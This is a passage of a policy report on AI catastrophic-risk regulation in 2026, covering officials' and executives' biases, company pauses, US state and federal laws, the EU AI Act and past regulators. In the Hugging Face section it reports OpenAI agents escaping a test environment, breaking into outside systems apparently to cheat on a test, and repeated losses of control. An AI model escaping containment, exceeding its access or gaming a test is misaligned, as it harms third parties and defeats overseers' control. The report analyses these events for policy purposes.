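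In *Representative policymakers?*, Brunetti and Pourieux (2026) asked 760 French local politicians and 655 other people to set a tax rate for a group of citizens. The politicians were more confident that they knew what citizens wanted, and they thought citizens wanted lower taxes. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the two groups behaved almost alike. Paying participants to follow citizens' wishes made no difference, which suggests that the politicians' views influenced their choices more than small payments did.

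Politicians also engage in motivated reasoning. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing views. Giving them more evidence made the misreading worse, so sending a skeptical official more AI safety reports might harden the official's opinion.

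One experiment gives more reason for optimism. *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues, 2023) studied how German legislators choose for a group whose members disagree, with the usual political pressures removed. The legislators cared much more about sparing people their least favorite outcome than about giving others their favorite. If they felt the same about AI, they would put avoiding a catastrophe ahead of gaining the largest possible benefit, at least when no election or party leader pulled them the other way.

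### Experiments cannot settle the comparison

Research on executives has found overconfidence, but it uses different methods. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives who kept their company's stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. Much of an executive's wealth already depends on the company, so keeping the options suggests great faith in its future. The odds of buying another company were 65 percent higher for these executives, and investors reacted worse to their purchases.

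Financial officers are also too sure of their forecasts. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from senior financial executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80 percent of the time, but the ranges did so only 36 percent of the time. Companies whose executives gave overly narrow ranges also tended to invest and borrow more.

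None of this shows that executives are more overconfident than officials. A finance minister might forecast the stock market just as badly, and a study of loan programs can't show whether that is true. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks, ideally forecasts about AI that researchers could later check. The leaders of AI companies may also be unusual among executives, since most of them chose to work on a technology they considered dangerous.

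Surveys of officials are no more conclusive. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*. Most supported federal oversight of AI, and Republican support grew after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, which suggests ignorance more than bias. But local officials don't negotiate with China or get blamed for a fall in the stock market, so their answers are a poor guide to what a president thinks. Nobody appears to have asked national leaders and AI executives the same question about catastrophic risk under conditions in which both could answer candidly.

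### Companies that asked for limits

Public behavior in 2026 is a less controlled test, and it did not fit the view that officials are cautious and companies reckless. The events began in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In terms of the formula, the new policy depends on *r*, which the old promise ignored.

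By June, Amodei wanted the government to do what Anthropic no longer promised to do alone. He proposed mandatory tests for risks including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published a legislative proposal with his essay and promised money to support it.

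Both leading developers then stopped some of their work over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses are weak evidence of public spirit, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them. The pauses also ended, and the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

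On September 12, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump rejected the idea within two days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump called the people who wanted to slow down a negative force. Later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

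Amodei went further on November 30. He said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and he asked Congress to require testing and to let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Brockman had earlier helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign for light rules.

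### Sincere warnings or a business strategy?

Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has made this charge in the most detail. He accepts that losing control of AI is a reasonable worry, but thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get rules that would keep start-ups out. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares Amodei's proposed regulator to a "DMV for AI", after the slow American offices that license drivers, and expects the delays to help China.

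Officials are right to discount a warning that could benefit the company giving it, but they should not ignore it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is very dangerous. Suppose also that a company would warn of the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings help the company get rules it likes. On hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate to 27 percent.

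Officials should give more weight to a costly action. If the company would delay a profitable model 30 percent of the time when the danger was real but only 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, a delay should raise an official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20 percent to 60 percent. So it is important to know how much Anthropic's delay actually cost.

Waiting set Anthropic back somewhat. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, and had released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. But it continued smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time.

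Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, WPXI reports. Something else may have moved the price, and shares often swing widely soon after a listing. But if investors liked the delay, either because customers value safety or because they expected rules that would hurt competitors more, the delay is weaker evidence of danger for officials.

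Anthropic's speed also makes its warnings look less sincere. The company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this pace with Amodei's public statements. But a leader who feared AI and believed rivals would build it anyway might also keep up the pace while asking for a law that slowed everyone, as might a leader who wanted the law mainly to hold back competitors.

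The content of the proposed law helps to tell these motives apart. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of most of its own AI research for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a long wait would hurt Anthropic at least as much as a competitor that relies less on AI. This is evidence against the idea that Amodei only wants to keep start-ups out. It is consistent with him wanting rules that bind his rivals as well as his own company, but both a sincere leader and a purely commercial one could want that.

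### Is the president biased toward speed?

Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't prove he is biased either. Under the formula, someone with the same stakes as society would accept a 17 percent chance of catastrophe if they thought China was 95 percent likely to build an equally dangerous system anyway. If Trump is right about China, American restraint would achieve little.

A president who declined to regulate AI only because of competition with China would have a strong reason to seek limits on both countries. Trump has rejected governing AI jointly with Xi, and he is open to some regulation, but not if it would cost investors a lot. This suggests that he sees a large benefit in developing AI quickly, apart from competing with China, or that he has adopted beliefs about the danger that suit such a benefit, though outsiders cannot tell which.

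Trump is also one official among many. Garekar describes Congress as divided. Former president Barack Obama and former vice president Kamala Harris called for public oversight of AI in September, though neither holds office, so they can ask for caution without being blamed if share prices fall. Company leaders disagree among themselves too, and Amodei's views may be as poor a guide to those of the next chief executive of a frontier developer as Trump's are to the next president's.

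Amodei and Trump could soon provide better evidence of their motives. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety by January. If he does so while Google takes the lead and Anthropic's shares fall, it will be much harder to call his warnings a business strategy. Trump could show that he objects only to falling behind China by supporting rules that barely slow American developers, such as a requirement to report serious incidents to the government.

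## What have governments done about AI risk so far?

The US Congress had passed no general law on AI by December 2026. The binding rules that deal with catastrophic risk come from the European Union and a few American states. The state laws mostly require companies to explain how they handle the risk, and let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Measure | What it asks of frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
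|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Avoid unreasonable risks of catastrophe; hire auditors every year | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire outside auditors every year | Became law in 2026 |
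| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies signed it in September 2026; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Report safety incidents; the bill would also limit new state rules | Pending, and under revision |
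| UK frontier AI bill | Unknown | The government has not introduced one |

### California's veto and what replaced it

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required frontier developers to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a "kill switch" for shutting it down, and pay outside auditors to check their safety practices every year. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

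In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a risky setting. That criticism is fair, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

SB 53 initially required less than SB 1047, and the legislature then removed some of its requirements. The table compares the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53 as an Assembly committee considered it in July 2025 and as Newsom signed it in September.

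| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | Developer publishes its own safety protocol | Developer publishes its own safety framework |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | Developer must describe how it responds to serious incidents |
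| Outside audits | Every year | Every year, starting in 2030 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Imminent threats to life | Report any safety incident within 72 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Employees who report dangers | Legal protection | Legal protection | Legal protection |

The audit requirement was the main provision that California's AI safety bill lost between July and September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. But according to the committee's analysis (California State Assembly, 2025), few firms could audit an AI developer, so the committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 to let the profession grow. Dropping it has therefore made little difference to the public so far.

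Two other California bills from the same two-year session concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. These organizations resemble the licensed verifiers that CSIS wants, but the legal protection could make a developer less careful if its certifier were lenient.

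SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, according to CalMatters (2025). The law sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

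This gives a developer a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test every model for a month with outside experts, and another promises a week of testing by its own staff. If both test for two weeks, only the first has broken the law. The fine is also small. In the first section's example, the release would earn its developer $2 billion, and a $1 million fine is 0.05 percent of that.

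Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law, SB 53, because it builds rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Ziosi (2026) defends it more persuasively in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Ziosi argues that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may act too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence that the state can check and legislators can use in later laws. On that view, the law should be judged less by its fines than by what officials learn from it.

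### New York, Illinois and the states that backed down

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and added an office to oversee the law.

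Illinois's SB 315, by state representative Daniel Didech, requires outside safety auditors, a requirement California had given up. It is the first American law to do so, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but can help with a framework that is too weak only if the law supplies a standard to judge it by.

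Elsewhere, the federal government has discouraged states from acting. Utah's HB 286, introduced by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but on February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

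In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block it. Under this legal pressure, and before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version lacks many of the old safety and testing requirements. Neither version was mainly about catastrophic risk, but other states could see that a similar lawsuit might threaten their own AI laws.

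### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration pressured Utah and Colorado after failing to get Congress to block state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans put a 10-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from a federal program to expand internet access.

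A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued. Preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. The FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures over the past year was a statute, and New York, California and Illinois still have their AI laws.

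Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to write a federal law on AI that both parties could accept. Their 269-page draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

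In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as Utah's bill. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These areas make up most of what the state laws on frontier AI cover.

On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed to turn this ban into "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. If Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, Illinois would keep its annual audit, and a state with no audit law would get the federal one. But if federal law required a public report within 15 days and a state required a confidential one within three, a court might have to decide which was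 more protective.

The industry's case for a single national rule is strongest for small companies, which find it hardest to follow 50 sets of laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on December 1 that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. His association estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The argument about small companies is also weaker for the FRONTIER Act, since few of them train models large enough to be covered.

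Fiefia objected on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division makes sense, but people would be less protected than they are now if Congress took over catastrophic risk and then did nothing.

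### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The only company it adds to those covered by Illinois's law is Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Unlike that law, the accord lets a company withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient.

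A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, with the option of an extension, to report on subjects that include cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation, according to a charter that Politico obtained and The White Rabbit Report relays in *The Task Force Is Real*. If the 120 days began with Clayton's appointment, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

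The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in October to coordinate its AI cases. It will pursue foreign agents, criminals and companies that misuse AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it has also absorbed the team created to challenge state AI laws, and its duties include advising on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". The same officials could therefore investigate an AI company and help it avoid a state safety law. Neither the task force nor the team it absorbed has the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

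### Europe's law and Britain's missing bill

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with biological weapons. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

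Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is still uncertain whether it will use them against a large American company. A fine would also risk a trade dispute with Washington.

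The EU has delayed another part of the Act. Rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the rules on AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The delay is part of the simplification that Birhane and colleagues attribute to the industry. But the bodies that write Europe's technical standards had also fallen behind, so companies would have had to obey the rules before the details were written. The delay matters to people whom an algorithm rejects for a job, but it hardly affects catastrophic risk, because it did not change the rules for the most capable models.

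Britain has moved more slowly. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's AI policy update of September 7, 2026 still listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Britain has an AI Security Institute, a government body whose experts test new models before release, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot make them fix the dangers it finds.

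### How governments responded to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether governments would act on a warning. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

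According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets, which seemed to be linked to such tests. Governments could hardly expect a clearer warning from an attack that did so little harm. Nobody died, investigators knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

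California had a law for collecting evidence about such incidents, but it did not apply. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists loss of control among the incidents developers must report, but under the law a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests meant to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it until someone was hurt.

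The EU's AI Act probably did not cover the attack either. OpenAI says the agents ran mainly on an internal research model, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The European Commission also could not yet impose fines in July. China's 2023 rules have a similar exemption for research.

Officials in the United States responded mostly with inquiries.

| When (2026) | What officials did | Kind of response |
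|---|---|---|
| August | A committee of California's Assembly held a hearing; Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | Inquiry |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions | Inquiry |
| September | The White House accord; a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents | Voluntary promises |
| October | California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI; Trump appointed the head of the Super Intelligence Force | Inquiry and policy study |
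| November | California sued OpenAI | Lawsuit that could lead to a binding order |

The inquiries came from both parties. Hawley, a Republican, said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after it detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Alabama's attorney general, also a Republican, is examining whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

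Most of what the public knows still comes from the companies. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A law like Illinois's requires a developer to hire an auditor even when there has been no embarrassing incident, although the auditor's independence still depends on the terms on which it is hired.

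The strongest response so far is the lawsuit against OpenAI by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit. The complaint also says an agent escaped during a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before a human stopped it. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

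Bonta is relying on old laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, as Dickinson would recommend. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If the court counted one violation per incident, they would pay a total of $400,000 for 80 incidents. It could count far more violations if it treated each misleading statement to a customer as one. An injunction would matter more, because the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a decision could take years.

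Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The vetoed bill's annual audits were due to begin in 2026. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, but might also have missed it or arrived too late, so it isn't certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna still wants a federal regulator instead.

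After the attack, OpenAI changed its position and asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for attacks on outsiders, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would address part of the gap. In September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three state laws, urged AI developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, because AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

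### How much of the delay did the industry cause?

Companies opposed most of the strict bills but did not always prevail. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws, which much of the industry wanted, by a margin of 98 votes. The evidence of industry influence is stronger for SB 53, where Winshell traces the weaker text to lobbying. For SB 1047, companies and the governor wanted the same result, which could reflect industry influence but doesn't prove it.

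Utah is a clearer case of government acting for its own reasons. The letter that preceded the bill's defeat came from the White House, which wants the United States to lead in AI and dislikes state rules. Its officials may have listened to the industry before writing the letter, but nobody has shown that a company asked for it.

California sued OpenAI despite having a large financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. AI brought the state $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so the official who sued does not have to balance the state's budget.

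Expertise is also scarce, as people interviewed by Wei and colleagues said in 2024. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show that companies and the state are drawing on the same few people, though not that anyone's advice was biased.

Some of the delay in Congress comes from rivalry over who gets to write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because it would take work away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

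### What the next Congress plans

Congress may tighten limits on chip exports before it passes AI safety rules. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add export limits to the annual defense bill, after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a law would be binding and might pass quickly, but it would not require American developers to test their AI systems.

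Democrats are also planning hearings on AI companies' safety incidents, both disclosed and undisclosed. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants a law requiring companies to report incidents and letting the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models. This proposal is close to what Amodei asked for in November.

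The FRONTIER Act is further along. According to Politico, Trahan's new version would require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She can probably get the bill through the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, so she would need at least four Republican votes to pass the bill, or 11 to override a veto by Trump. The original version offered Republicans a limit on state laws in return for federal rules. A federal minimum that allows stricter state laws gives safety advocates more of what they want, but it removes the main reason Republicans had to vote for the bill.

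## What made regulators of other dangerous industries firm or weak?

If Congress passes an AI law, an agency will have to enforce it. American agencies that regulate other dangerous industries have sometimes stood up to companies and sometimes deferred to them. Four well-known cases suggest some of the reasons.

| Case | What it tests | When did the government act? |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs: thalidomide, 1960–62 | Making companies prove safety before they sell | The regulator refused approval before anyone there knew of the harm; Congress acted after thousands of injuries abroad |
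| Nuclear power: the Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | Promoting and policing an industry in one agency | Before a reactor accident had killed any member of the public |
| Offshore drilling: Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Revenue goals and gifts from industry | After 11 workers died |
| Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Letting the manufacturer do safety checks for the regulator | After two crashes killed 346 people |

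Famous cases are not a fair sample. Suppose 50 agencies both promote and police an industry, and each has a 10 percent chance of a disaster, the same as agencies that only police. About five of the 50 will have a disaster. Investigators will find a conflict of interest in all five, but nobody will investigate the other 45. Excessive caution also produces few famous cases, because patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that a regulator delayed it. The four cases are therefore better evidence of how a feature makes a regulator firm or weak than of how much that feature matters.

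### Drugs: the company had to prove safety

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the evidence was inadequate. Each time Merrell sent more, the 60 days started again. According to the FDA's histories of the case, the company contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who backed her.

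Kelsey objected first to gaps in the data on thalidomide, and then to signs of nerve damage that a doctor had described in the *British Medical Journal*. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she thought that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus, so she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company had none. In November 1961, doctors in Germany linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials.

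Kelsey could refuse the drug because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. If the law had required her to prove that it was dangerous, she would have had to allow it onto the market, because that proof did not exist yet.

Congress had passed the 1938 law only after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Thalidomide revived a drug bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had been losing support. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and the bill passed both chambers that autumn without a dissenting vote. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it ended approval by default.

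The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law, which required stricter proof, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients overall. Other researchers doubt that the law caused the whole decline, which had begun before 1962.

### Nuclear power: promoting and policing

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, describes commissioners who worried that strict rules would stop the industry before it got started. By the early 1970s, some of the AEC's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would prevent a meltdown, and public hearings exposed the disagreement.

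Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency. Fear of accidents was one reason, but after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon had also wanted an agency that could license plants faster.

Officials may take years to change how they work after a law separates promotion from regulation. The new regulator inherited its staff and many of its habits from the AEC. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC.

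A regulator whose only duty is safety can also become too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but not for useful power plants that never get built. In 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

### Offshore drilling: revenue, gifts and too few experts

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and inspected their rigs. Leasing and collection brought in billions of dollars a year. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had taken priority over safety. An Interior Department review board counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

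Gifts to staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) got more attention. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in an MMS program that sold oil and gas for the government had accepted gifts from companies. A 2010 report on an MMS inspection office in Louisiana found that staff had accepted hunting trips and football tickets, and that one inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. But neither the program nor the Louisiana office oversaw the Deepwater Horizon, so the gifts are evidence of the agency's culture more than an explanation of the disaster.

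Lack of expertise explains more of the weakness of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). On April 20, 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig misread a pressure test that should have warned them that oil and gas could enter the well, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people. MMS rules did not require the test or explain how to interpret it. Four days earlier, the agency had approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well on the same day it received the plan. An inspector who had never accepted a gift might have approved it just as quickly.

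A month after the explosion, the interior secretary began to divide the agency into three bodies, for leasing, revenue and safety.

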